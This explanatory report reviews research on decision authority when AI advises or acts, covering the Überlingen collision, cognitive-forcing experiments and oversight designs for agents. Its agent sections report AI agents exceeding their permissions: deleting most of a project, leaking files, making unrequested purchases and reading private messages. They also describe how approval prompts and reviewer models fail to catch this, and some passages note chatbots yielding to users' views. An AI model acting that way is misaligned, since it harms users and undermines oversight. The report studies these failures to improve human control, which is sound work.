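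| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker has to do | Where they found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | The worker | Check the AI's suggestion and own the outcome | Radiologists and other physicians |
| Arbiter | The AI | Explain the AI's decision to a customer | Bankers and loan officers |
| Manager | The AI's output is the default | Follow it or justify departing from it | Restaurant crews, a recruiting director, a marketing manager |

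These roles describe an AI's position in a workplace, while the four roles are defined by what an AI contributes. The same recommender could therefore be an assistant in one firm and a manager in another.

The loan staff had the clearest mismatch between authority and accountability. An automated system approved or refused each loan, but customers put their questions to the staff. One banker described herself as "the person sitting in front of the customer". A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and he could only tell the second that he didn't know why. Two branch managers thought the system missed the context of bankruptcies that had followed medical bills or natural disasters, but they had little opportunity to add it.

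Lee and colleagues call this *accountability-authority asymmetry*, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes although authority over those outcomes has shifted partly or wholly to the AI. The asymmetry is unfair, but it doesn't by itself confuse the banker, who knows that the system decides. Confusion arises when other people don't know this. A customer who thinks the banker refused her may spend an hour trying to persuade the banker, who can't change the decision, and a regional manager may blame the banker for the refusal.

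In the manager role, workers may be unsure whether the AI's output is a recommendation or an instruction. The recruiting director said that his team usually adopted the AI's recommendation unless someone had a very strong reason to object. In his words, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Although the output is formally a recommendation, the burden of proof falls on whoever disagrees with it, and a new colleague could easily take it for an instruction. The restaurant crew had the opposite mismatch between formal and effective authority. One member described following the scheduling system for a while after each inspection and then going back to what the crew preferred.

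Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe how a machine's output can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, even if the system does not understand its role. A weekly inspection does more to make a schedule binding than anything the software displays.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Every assistant was also in healthcare and every arbiter in finance, so some of the differences between the roles may come from the industries. However, a larger field study, *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025), found the same mismatch in three organisations: a German bank where AI decided on loans, a biotechnology company where it selected seeds, and a consumer goods firm where it selected job candidates. Between 2018 and 2025, the researchers observed the work and held 139 interviews and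 informal conversations. In each organisation, experts could no longer easily overrule the AI but still had to present its decisions to clients. The recruiters' clients, for example, were senior managers who needed staff.

Mayer and colleagues found that some experts rebuilt their authority by explaining the AI's decisions well. Their success depended partly on whether clients saw their knowledge as unique, and whether they had enough contact with clients to learn what the clients needed. When experts adapted their explanations to those needs, clients accepted the decisions and the experts strengthened their own position. Without such explanations, clients could neither understand nor endorse the decisions.

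"Authority" in that study means that clients accept what the expert presents, and a recruiter can regain that acceptance without regaining control over the outcome. A good explanation might therefore increase the confusion, because a senior manager who hears a fluent case for candidate B will naturally assume that the recruiter chose her. The explanation may also be only partly true. The bank's consultants, for example, worked from a one-page set of rules that approximated why the AI had refused a loan.

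### Two authorities that conflict

Sometimes two sources both have a claim to be obeyed, and nobody has settled which takes priority. A clear case is the mid-air collision near Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, which killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were both flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of an air traffic control centre in Zurich.

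Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the ground. TCAS is conventional automation, but its position is like that of an AI adviser with a recommendation to give and seconds in which to give it. When two equipped aircraft get too close, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, reconstructs what happened:

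| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev starts to descend. In the same second, TCAS tells it to climb and tells the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:59 | A copilot in the Tupolev says that TCAS is telling them to climb. The pilot in command answers, "He is guiding us down" |
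| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't notice the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot points this out |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller didn't know that he was contradicting TCAS, because the system didn't send its advisories to the ground. He was working alone at two workstations and had a third aircraft to guide, while the telephone had a fault and part of his own warning system was switched off for maintenance.

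The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. Their operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations as one of the systemic causes of the accident. It also thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. The only person to question the descent was a copilot in a back seat who had no official function on the flight.

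The aircraft collided because the two crews obeyed different authorities, not because a crew trusted a human too much or a machine too little. If both crews had obeyed the same source, either one, the aircraft would probably have stayed apart. If both had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had listened only to the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

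In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots should have to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its rules to that effect in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. The version in UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. (ACAS is the general name for systems like TCAS.)

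The rule covers responsibility as well as obedience. *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, explains that once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from the others affected and so, unlike the banker who explains a refused loan, doesn't answer for something outside their control. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* keeps the pilot in command responsible at all times for taking whatever action will best avoid a collision.

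The rule is clear, but some documents still leave room for doubt. A European Union (2025) regulation still defines the advisory as an indication "recommending a manoeuvre", so a pilot who knew only the definition would think it was optional. A decade after the rule changed, EASA (2013), Europe's aviation safety agency, warned that crews might read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft. Whether an output is advice or an order depends on the rules around it, and people often learn those rules from outdated documents.

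### An agent that follows the wrong person

In the cases so far, people misjudged an AI's authority or each other's, but an AI agent can also misjudge people's authority. It may receive instructions from several people, find more in old emails and documents, and have to work out which ones it should follow.

Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that firms describe authority in several places that drift apart, including job roles, written procedures and software permissions. None of them may match who really decides. He borrows an example in which a treasurer has the power to pay invoices but needs the department head's consent above $500. With some invented details, a firm could give three answers to the question of who can approve an invoice for $5,000:

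| Where the agent looks | Who can approve the invoice |
| --- | --- |
| Payment software | The treasurer, because nobody entered the limit |
| Written policy | The treasurer, with the department head's consent |
| Everyday practice | The head's deputy, because the head is always travelling |

A human assistant who had worked there for a year would ask the deputy, while an agent that checks only the software would pay on the treasurer's word. Shariff's main claim is that such gaps already existed, and that agents remove the human judgment that used to make up for them.

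The claim is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Shariff, an independent researcher, presents the framework as a research agenda. He proposes a score for how far a firm's documented authority differs from its practice, and says that nobody has tested the method yet. Agents have acted on things that may have belonged to someone else, such as the computing job that one of Anthropic's agents tried to delete, but it isn't known how often they obey the wrong person.

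Teaching agents to follow everyday practice wouldn't fully solve the problem either. An agent can't tell from past approvals whether the deputy's habit of approving invoices is a sensible arrangement that the head knows about or exactly what the $500 limit was meant to prevent.

Authority confusion can also arise within teams of AI agents. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) notes that developers give agents labels such as "planner" or "critic", which describe what an agent does but may not specify what it has the right to decide. A critic may find a serious flaw in an experiment without having the authority to stop it. If the planner treats the objection as a comment and the researcher assumes it was a veto, the experiment goes ahead while everyone believes that somebody has checked it.

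### Which roles invite which confusion

No study has compared the four AI roles on this point, so the following is an inference from how they work.

| Role | Likely confusion | In the hiring committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommender | People treat its advice as the decision, or have to answer for a recommendation they couldn't really refuse | The personnel office rejects A and C as soon as the AI ranks B first |
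| Explainer | People take the person who passes on its reasons for the person who decided | C appeals to the recruiter who explained her rejection |
| Deliberator | People disagree about whether the discussion has settled the matter | The AI concedes a point about C, and one member thinks that C is now the agreed choice |
| Executor | It acts on the wrong person's instruction, or on one of two that conflict | The chair says to send the offer, the finance director says to wait, and the agent sends it |

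An explainer that names no option probably carries the least risk of confusion, since it produces nothing that looks like a decision. It may still have considerable effective authority by leaving out facts. The executor's mistakes are the hardest to undo because its output is an action. The other committee members may hear of the disagreement only after B has read her offer.

### How to tell whether confusion is present

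A high approval rate is poor evidence of authority confusion. The Claude Code users who approved nearly every action could have known what their approval meant, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who approves everything may be acting sensibly. Zheng and colleagues consider approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise it risks becoming "ceremonial". This is a good test of whether the approver has effective authority, but it doesn't show whether they are confused, because a person can know that their approval is ceremonial.

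Confusion is a matter of what people believe, so the direct way to find it is to ask them. Before the outcome is known, each person involved could answer the same few questions separately:

- Who is entitled to settle this?
- Which step makes it final?
- Who could still stop or reverse it, and how?
- Who will have to answer for it?

If the chair says the committee's vote decides who is hired and the personnel officer says the AI's ranking does, they are confused about authority even if the vote and the ranking both favour B. Everyone may also give the same answer and be wrong, so someone has to compare the answers with the written rules and with what the software permits. For an executor, checking what the software permits is most important. If everyone believes the chair has to approve each offer, but the agent's email account can send one without her, they have misunderstood who can make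 the final choice.

Authority confusion can also be visible in behaviour. Customers may appeal to staff who have no power to help them, employees may ask an AI for permission they don't need, and an agent's log may show that it acted for someone with no right to instruct it. A rehearsal can reveal more than waiting for such incidents. The committee could give the agent conflicting instructions about a fictitious candidate, one from the chair and one from the finance director, and see which it follows and whether anyone is surprised.

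## Designs that keep the choice with people when AI advises

A hiring committee can know the choice is its own and still approve whatever the AI suggests. Designers have tried to prevent this by changing when the advice appears, what people must do before using it, and what the screen shows about it.

### Cognitive forcing

Many of these designs borrow the *cognitive forcing function* from medicine. This is a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a rule that a doctor must explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They suspected that people rarely think through each AI explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is.

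In one study, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In three others, participants saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button.

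| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced the share of people who followed the AI's wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%, but it didn't significantly improve overall performance. Judging by the averages, this seems to be because the share of people who chose the right ingredient when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. When the AI was wrong, people did much better with no AI than with any of the forcing designs.

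The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which works best. The paper also concludes that forcing helped people more if they enjoy effortful thinking. That holds for getting both the ingredient and its replacement right, but people who enjoy such thinking less also became much better at finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

### Answering before seeing the AI

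If each committee member ranks A, B and C before the AI names anyone, the AI's answer can't anchor their first ranking, and they can compare that answer with their own.

People who answer before seeing AI advice can still judge it poorly. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people answered questions, including some from the LSAT, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was wrong. Accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36% to 46%. It would have been about 50% if people had always copied the AI, and 62% if they had ended with the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. Everyone answered first, so the study doesn't show how people would have done if they had seen the advice before answering.

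The diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues compared physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice with physicians who saw the advice first. Answering first did not clearly improve accuracy, and it took about a minute longer per case, though that difference could be due to chance. Answering first is therefore probably a poor choice when the AI is much better than the person.

It also takes time that people may not have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents that varied in relevance and trustworthiness and asked them to write a reasoned decision on a civic question. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and a chatbot was available for all, part or none of that time. The essay scores depended mainly on how many valid arguments people made:

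| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, those who got it at the end did better, although none of the differences between individual groups was significant. They also scored no higher than people with no chatbot, but their essays were less one-sided. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. A committee with a week to decide can probably start without the AI's opinion, but one with only ten minutes probably needs it from the start.

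### Advice on request or after a delay

An AI that advises only on request lets people decide whether they need help. This should keep the AI from influencing easy decisions, and it avoids the resistance that unsolicited advice can provoke. But someone who is confidently wrong has little reason to ask. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a button for requesting advice did about as well as the other forcing designs, but that is thin evidence for a feature so easy to build.

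Delaying the AI's advice gives people time to form their own view. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites earlier work in which well-framed delays improved decisions. But people can spend the delay doing nothing, so Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a system in *Who Thinks First?* that waits for evidence of thought rather than for a fixed time.

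In one experiment, 398 participants wrote a short essay for or against a four-day working week. One group had an ordinary chatbot. A second group had a chatbot that worked as a tutor and wouldn't write text for them until their own draft contained a position and a supporting argument. A third group had the same tutor, but each person's writing feature unlocked after the time it had taken someone in the second group to unlock theirs. A fourth group had no AI. Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages for errors, without AI help.

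The timer often unlocked the writing feature before people had done the thinking. Of the 60 people for whom it did so, 38 hadn't yet written both a position and an argument, including 16 who hadn't written anything.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Unlocked by timer | Unlocked by own draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | 47% | 25% | 27% |
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
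| Minutes spent checking passages | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |

People who had to write something first copied much less from the AI than those with the ordinary chatbot. They spent longer on the essay but saved just as much time when checking the passages. But they weren't significantly more accurate at judging the passages, and all four groups were right 62% to 66% of the time.

The case for tracking people's drafts instead of using a timer is weaker. The two groups copied similar amounts, and the main difference was that the second group checked passages about three minutes faster. The researchers also recruited the timer group later, and a software fault kept 14 of its members from getting the writing feature.

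### Questions and extra steps

Answering first and waiting are both kinds of *friction*, which is anything a designer adds to make people slow down and think. Other kinds make people work on the advice itself, in the hope that they will notice errors they would otherwise miss.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 participants to judge AI drafts for writing tasks such as analysing product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft for each task, and the researchers had planted errors in three of the five tasks. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both sets, and some answered none.

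People who considered the assumptions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than people who considered the what-if questions. The group with no questions fell between them and did not differ significantly from either. The claim in the paper's abstract that the assumption questions reduced over-reliance is therefore too strong. Participants also found the what-if questions more helpful, so their opinions did not reliably indicate which questions worked better.

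As published, a second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between participants, contradicts the first. It ranks the four groups' accuracy in exactly the opposite order and also reverses which tasks were harder. It may have modelled wrong judgements instead of right ones. If so, it would favour the assumption questions.

Another approach is to have people check the AI's work in stages. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that showing the intermediate steps and answers helped in some situations, such as hard tasks where the AI's advice was misleading. But people who misjudged the intermediate steps sometimes rejected good final advice.

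### When friction makes decisions worse

Two common objections to friction are that it annoys people and that it makes them ignore good advice. The evidence on annoyance is mixed. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment found the forcing designs more complex than the simple ones, and people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Su and colleagues found that having to write first took more effort but detected no increase in frustration or disruption. Their participants used the system only once, however. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, warn that people may get used to friction and stop responding to it, and that it can backfire when time is short.

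The second objection is more serious, because a design can reduce over-reliance and still lead to worse decisions. The earlier example of a hundred decisions shows how. The person there switched to the AI's answer in about two thirds of disagreements, whether or not it was right. Suppose that friction halves either all of this switching or only the switching to wrong answers:

| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final accuracy |
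| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No friction | 80% | 9% | 77% |
| Half as much switching of every kind | 60% | 18% | 73.5% |
| Half as much switching to wrong answers only | 60% | 9% | 81% |

Over-reliance is the same in the last two rows, but accuracy differs by 7.5 points. Measuring only over-reliance doesn't show whether a design makes people think about the advice or just reject more of it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* therefore divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means they can't tell right advice from wrong. The study's interventions reduced over-reliance but generally didn't improve this ratio.

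An employer should therefore find out whether its staff tend to accept bad advice or fail to use good advice before it adds friction. Friction would probably have done harm among the Kenyan clinical officers, who often didn't act on good advice.

### An AI that changes role with its accuracy

An AI could give an answer when it is likely to be right and offer only evidence when it isn't. This should reduce over-reliance on the AI in hard cases while still giving people good advice in easy ones. Ma and colleagues suggested this design after their news-sorting experiment, but it remains largely untested.

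Whether the AI should name an answer depends on whether it is more accurate than the person on that type of case. Suppose a person answering yes-or-no questions follows the AI in half of all disagreements, regardless of who is right. Naming the answer then changes the person's accuracy by half the difference between the AI's accuracy and their own. If a recruiter correctly judges 75% of both common and rare work permits, while the AI is right about 90% of common permits and 60% of rare ones, naming the answer would raise the recruiter's accuracy by 7.5 points on common permits and lower it by 7.5 on rare ones. The AI should therefore name answers for this recruiter only on common permits, but for a novice who is right half the time, it should name them on both.

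The right role for an AI depends on the user as well as the AI, so a fixed rule such as "recommend when more than 70% confident" can be wrong for some users. The rule also fails if the AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, a problem La Rosa and Beretta raise for systems that show confidence scores or decline to answer hard questions.

Some indirect evidence supports the idea. An algorithm by Li and colleagues reduced over-reliance by selecting comments according to whether the person or the model was likely to be right. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. An AI that withholds advice on rare permits would give users a similar signal, provided they know why it does so.

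This design doesn't suit the choice between A, B and C, because the committee has no record of the AI's accuracy on such choices. It could suit smaller questions within the decision, such as whether a certificate is genuine.

### Stating who decides

A screen can label the AI's output as advice and name the person who decides. These labels take very little effort to add. They should reduce confusion about who has authority, and they might also make people more careful.

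Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether statements about responsibility improve decisions. They asked 96 physicians in China to diagnose ten written cases and gave them advice from GPT-5.2 after each initial diagnosis. Physicians who read nothing about responsibility were right 59.2% of the time. Those told that physicians were fully responsible scored 59.6%, and those told that responsibility was shared equally scored 49.6%, though that drop could be due to chance. A fourth group, which got cues about responsibility when they and the AI disagreed, scored 71.7%, significantly more than the first group.

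It may therefore help to remind people of their responsibility when they have a disagreement to settle. But each group had only 24 physicians, and the other two groups with statements also saw reminders before finalising their diagnoses, so timing may not explain the whole difference. The fourth group also changed their diagnoses more often than the first, so the cue may have worked by getting physicians to accept good advice, which is useful but isn't independent judgement.

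The trial measured accuracy but not who the physicians thought was entitled to decide, so whether a label reduces authority confusion is still an open question. A label also has to be true, and "advice only" misdescribes how an office works if staff have to defend every departure from the AI's ranking. A more useful label would read "The committee decides by majority vote on Friday, and any member can ask to reopen the ranking."

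A label about responsibility differs from a general warning that the AI makes mistakes. Such warnings have mostly had weak effects. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, however, a reminder to verify the advice was the only intervention that significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad on LSAT questions. Warnings may do little to protect the organisation that displays them. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

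### When nobody has designed the decision

An employer can build these steps into its own software. A committee member who asks a general chatbot "Should we hire B?" doesn't get these steps, because nobody designed the chatbot for that decision. It may respond with an answer, a list of considerations or a question about her own view, depending on her request and how the developer trained the model.

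AI developers publish rules for how their models should advise people. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior". *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", it says the model should help people make their own decisions without steering them, and give critical feedback when appropriate. But most of the guidelines "can be overridden by users and developers".

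Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has similar aims. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own affairs, offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views. It should also be honest when it disagrees, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. One reason is that a model talking to so many people could have an outsized effect on what a society believes.

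Under both documents, a model can disagree with the committee member about B and should then leave the decision to her. They differ more in emphasis, with the constitution focusing on how reliance affects people's thinking and OpenAI's announcement on how much control users and developers have over the model. Neither approach can make people answer before the model does, and the committee member can still ask for only a name.

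AI systems also don't always follow written instructions. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physician's answers influenced both GPT-4's diagnoses and its advice on what to do next, despite its instructions. GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's next steps in 52% of the sampled cases when it had seen them, compared with 24% when it hadn't. When it answered second, it also left out the comparison of the two views in 10% of cases, although that comparison was a central part of the design.

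That was an older model following researchers' instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models follow their developers' rules. The debates by Jiang and colleagues provide similar evidence, since the chatbots moved substantially towards their human partners' positions. A chatbot that gives in easily leaves the choice with the user, but it doesn't provide the honest disagreement that both companies want.

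### The hiring decision redesigned

The committee could combine several of these designs when it chooses between A, B and C:

| Step | What the committee does | AI's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Set the rules | Records that its majority vote is final, and agrees how much each criterion counts | None |
| 2. Read the evidence | Reads the facts about each candidate, in alphabetical order and with links to the sources | Explainer, without a ranking |
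| 3. Rank alone | Each member privately ranks the candidates and writes down the main reason | None |
| 4. Discuss | Compares the rankings and argues about the largest differences | Deliberator, which posts short replies to everyone and argues against its own view as well as for it |
| 5. Request a recommendation, if a majority wants one | Reads it alongside the label "advice only" | Recommender, in a new session that contains only the files and the agreed criteria |
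| 6. Vote | Votes, and anyone who has changed their ranking records why | None |

The members rank the candidates at step 3, before the AI has offered an opinion that could anchor them. The AI assesses the candidates in a new session at step 5 because a model that has followed the discussion may repeat the majority's view. The recommendation is optional because nobody can check how good the AI is at choosing between these candidates. Writing down reasons at step 6 prompts members to think at the point of disagreement, and the reasons can be checked later to see whether members changed their minds because of a fact or the AI's ranking.

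Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole, and it would take far too long for two hundred applications. If the committee had only an hour for the final three, it could drop steps 4 and 5. It would still have the AI's help with the reading at the start, when people under time pressure benefited most in the experiment by Zhi and colleagues.

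## Designs that keep the choice with people when AI acts

Once the committee has voted and an agent takes over, what matters is whether the agent does what the members decided and nothing else. Designers have five main ways to keep its actions under a person's control:

| Design | Who settles whether an action goes ahead | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every action | The user | Just before each action |
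| Automated review | A second model, which follows criteria from the developer and the user | Just before each action |
| Standing rules | The user | In advance for "allow" and "never", just before the action for "ask" |
| Approval of a plan | The user for the main steps, the agent for the details | Before the work starts |
| Enforced limits outside the model | Whoever sets up the agent's access | Before the agent starts, for everything it might try |

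Products usually combine several of these.

### Approving every action

An approval prompt gives the user the final choice over each step. If the agent proposes to email a file to someone, for example, it must wait until the user agrees. The prompt protects her only if she reads it and can tell from it what will happen.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, for example by deleting or leaking them. User review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little to judge the action. (A few reports involved both.)

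*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering one prompt after another. It can lead people to switch the prompts off. Zhong and colleagues think this happened in the 80 cases, since a single session can produce hundreds of prompts. Uninformative prompts are a separate problem that reducing the number of prompts wouldn't fix, because even an attentive person can't tell what they are approving. One example in the study is a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script contains, so nobody could tell which files it would change.

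The reports can't show how often approval fails, because a user who stops a bad action has little reason to report it. Anthropic measured this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

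That decline fits approval fatigue, but the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failures. They were working in a test environment on projects that weren't their own, and may have assumed nothing could go badly wrong. People may not realise how little they check. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, although 34% said they had become less careful over time.

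### Automated review by a model

Claude Code's auto mode is an example of automated review. According to Anthropic, it works like this:

1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do those that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Edits inside the project folder go ahead too, because the user can review them later.
3. The reviewing model judges everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
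4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the person.

In the test with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the reviewer stopped alone.

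However, it is easier to identify a clearly dangerous command than to tell whether the user wanted a particular action. Anthropic reports that in an earlier test on 52 real cases of overreach, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it, for instance because the user had approved something similar before. The chair knows whether "tell the candidates" was meant to include A and C, but a reviewing model has to infer this, as the agent did.

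In practice, the reviewer in this design has most of the authority over individual actions. That may well be an improvement for users who would otherwise approve everything. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

### Standing rules

Standing rules let people decide in advance what an agent may do. The committee could allow its agent to read the candidates' files, forbid it to delete anything, and require it to ask before sending an email. This should mean fewer approval requests and fewer careless approvals.

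Yan tested the idea with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The agent attempted 18 actions: 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a reviewing model let 8 actions through and left the other 10 to the person, including all 7 cases of overreach. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

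| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but excluding those participants gave a similar result.

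The rules themselves allowed little overreach. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

When prompted about overreach, people in the rules group approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that approved every action. The number of prompts can't explain this, because the rules group saw fewer. Some of the gap may arise because people who had chosen "never" didn't get a prompt, which left more permissive people to answer. But that can't be the whole explanation, because across all seven overreach actions, with or without a prompt, 60% went ahead in the rules group and 40% in the other. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't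 test this.

### Why "ask" postpones the choice

People who choose "allow" or "never" for an action decide in advance what will happen. Choosing "ask" establishes only that the person will decide later, so when the agent is about to act, they see the same prompt as someone who has set no rules.

This can let overreach through, as the participants' rules on private information show. The agent tried to access private information twice during the day, and both attempts were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without affecting any necessary work. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and they approved 32 of the 46 resulting requests.

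Choosing "ask" was still reasonable, because participants didn't know what the agent would try to do. The other three kinds of action included necessary ones, such as paying for the ride to the airport, so someone who chose "never" for spending would have had no ride.

Approving overreach is also not clearly a failure. The overreach included a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 88% of the people asked to approve every action accepted it. Someone who knowingly accepts a helpful extra has kept the choice. A stronger objection to the rules is that they brought outcomes no closer than automated review did to what participants had said before the task that they wanted. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so their sense of control is a poor measure of how much overreach they blocked.

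Narrower rules could settle more in advance. The committee might allow emails to B and have the agent ask before it writes to anyone else. Yan suggests that software could propose such a rule after repeated approvals and let the user confirm it. Salerno and colleagues point out why confirmation is important: repeated approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline rather than a real preference.

### Approving a plan

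Users who approve an agent's plan make one larger decision before the work starts instead of many small ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a programming agent that presents its plan for comment and later its finished code for review.

A plan can reveal mistakes that are easy to miss in a prompt about a single action. The chair might read that the agent will draft the offer, send it to B and then send rejections to A and C. She could then see that the rejections should wait until B accepts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual actions, as the figures on executors showed. They may read plans more closely, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

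Even a good plan leaves the agent to decide details such as the wording of a letter. The agent may also depart from the plan, so the software has to compare the agent's actions with what the person approved and ask the person again when the two differ. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred to confirm steps along the way instead of only at the end. Confirming along the way can catch an early error before it spoils the later steps.

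### Limits outside the model

An enforced limit, such as the read-only access that would have protected Yue's inbox, may come from an administrator rather than the user.

Such limits are difficult to set in the right place. Zhong and colleagues found that tight limits often block legitimate work, which leads people to switch them off. One user disabled delete protection to let an agent clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Loose limits leave everything inside them unprotected. A filter that blocks particular commands is also weaker than a limit on the files themselves, because an agent can delete a file in many ways.

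Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that stores an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The user can review the actual changes at the end instead of guessing at them from the agent's commands. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the system (99%), and users had to intervene less.

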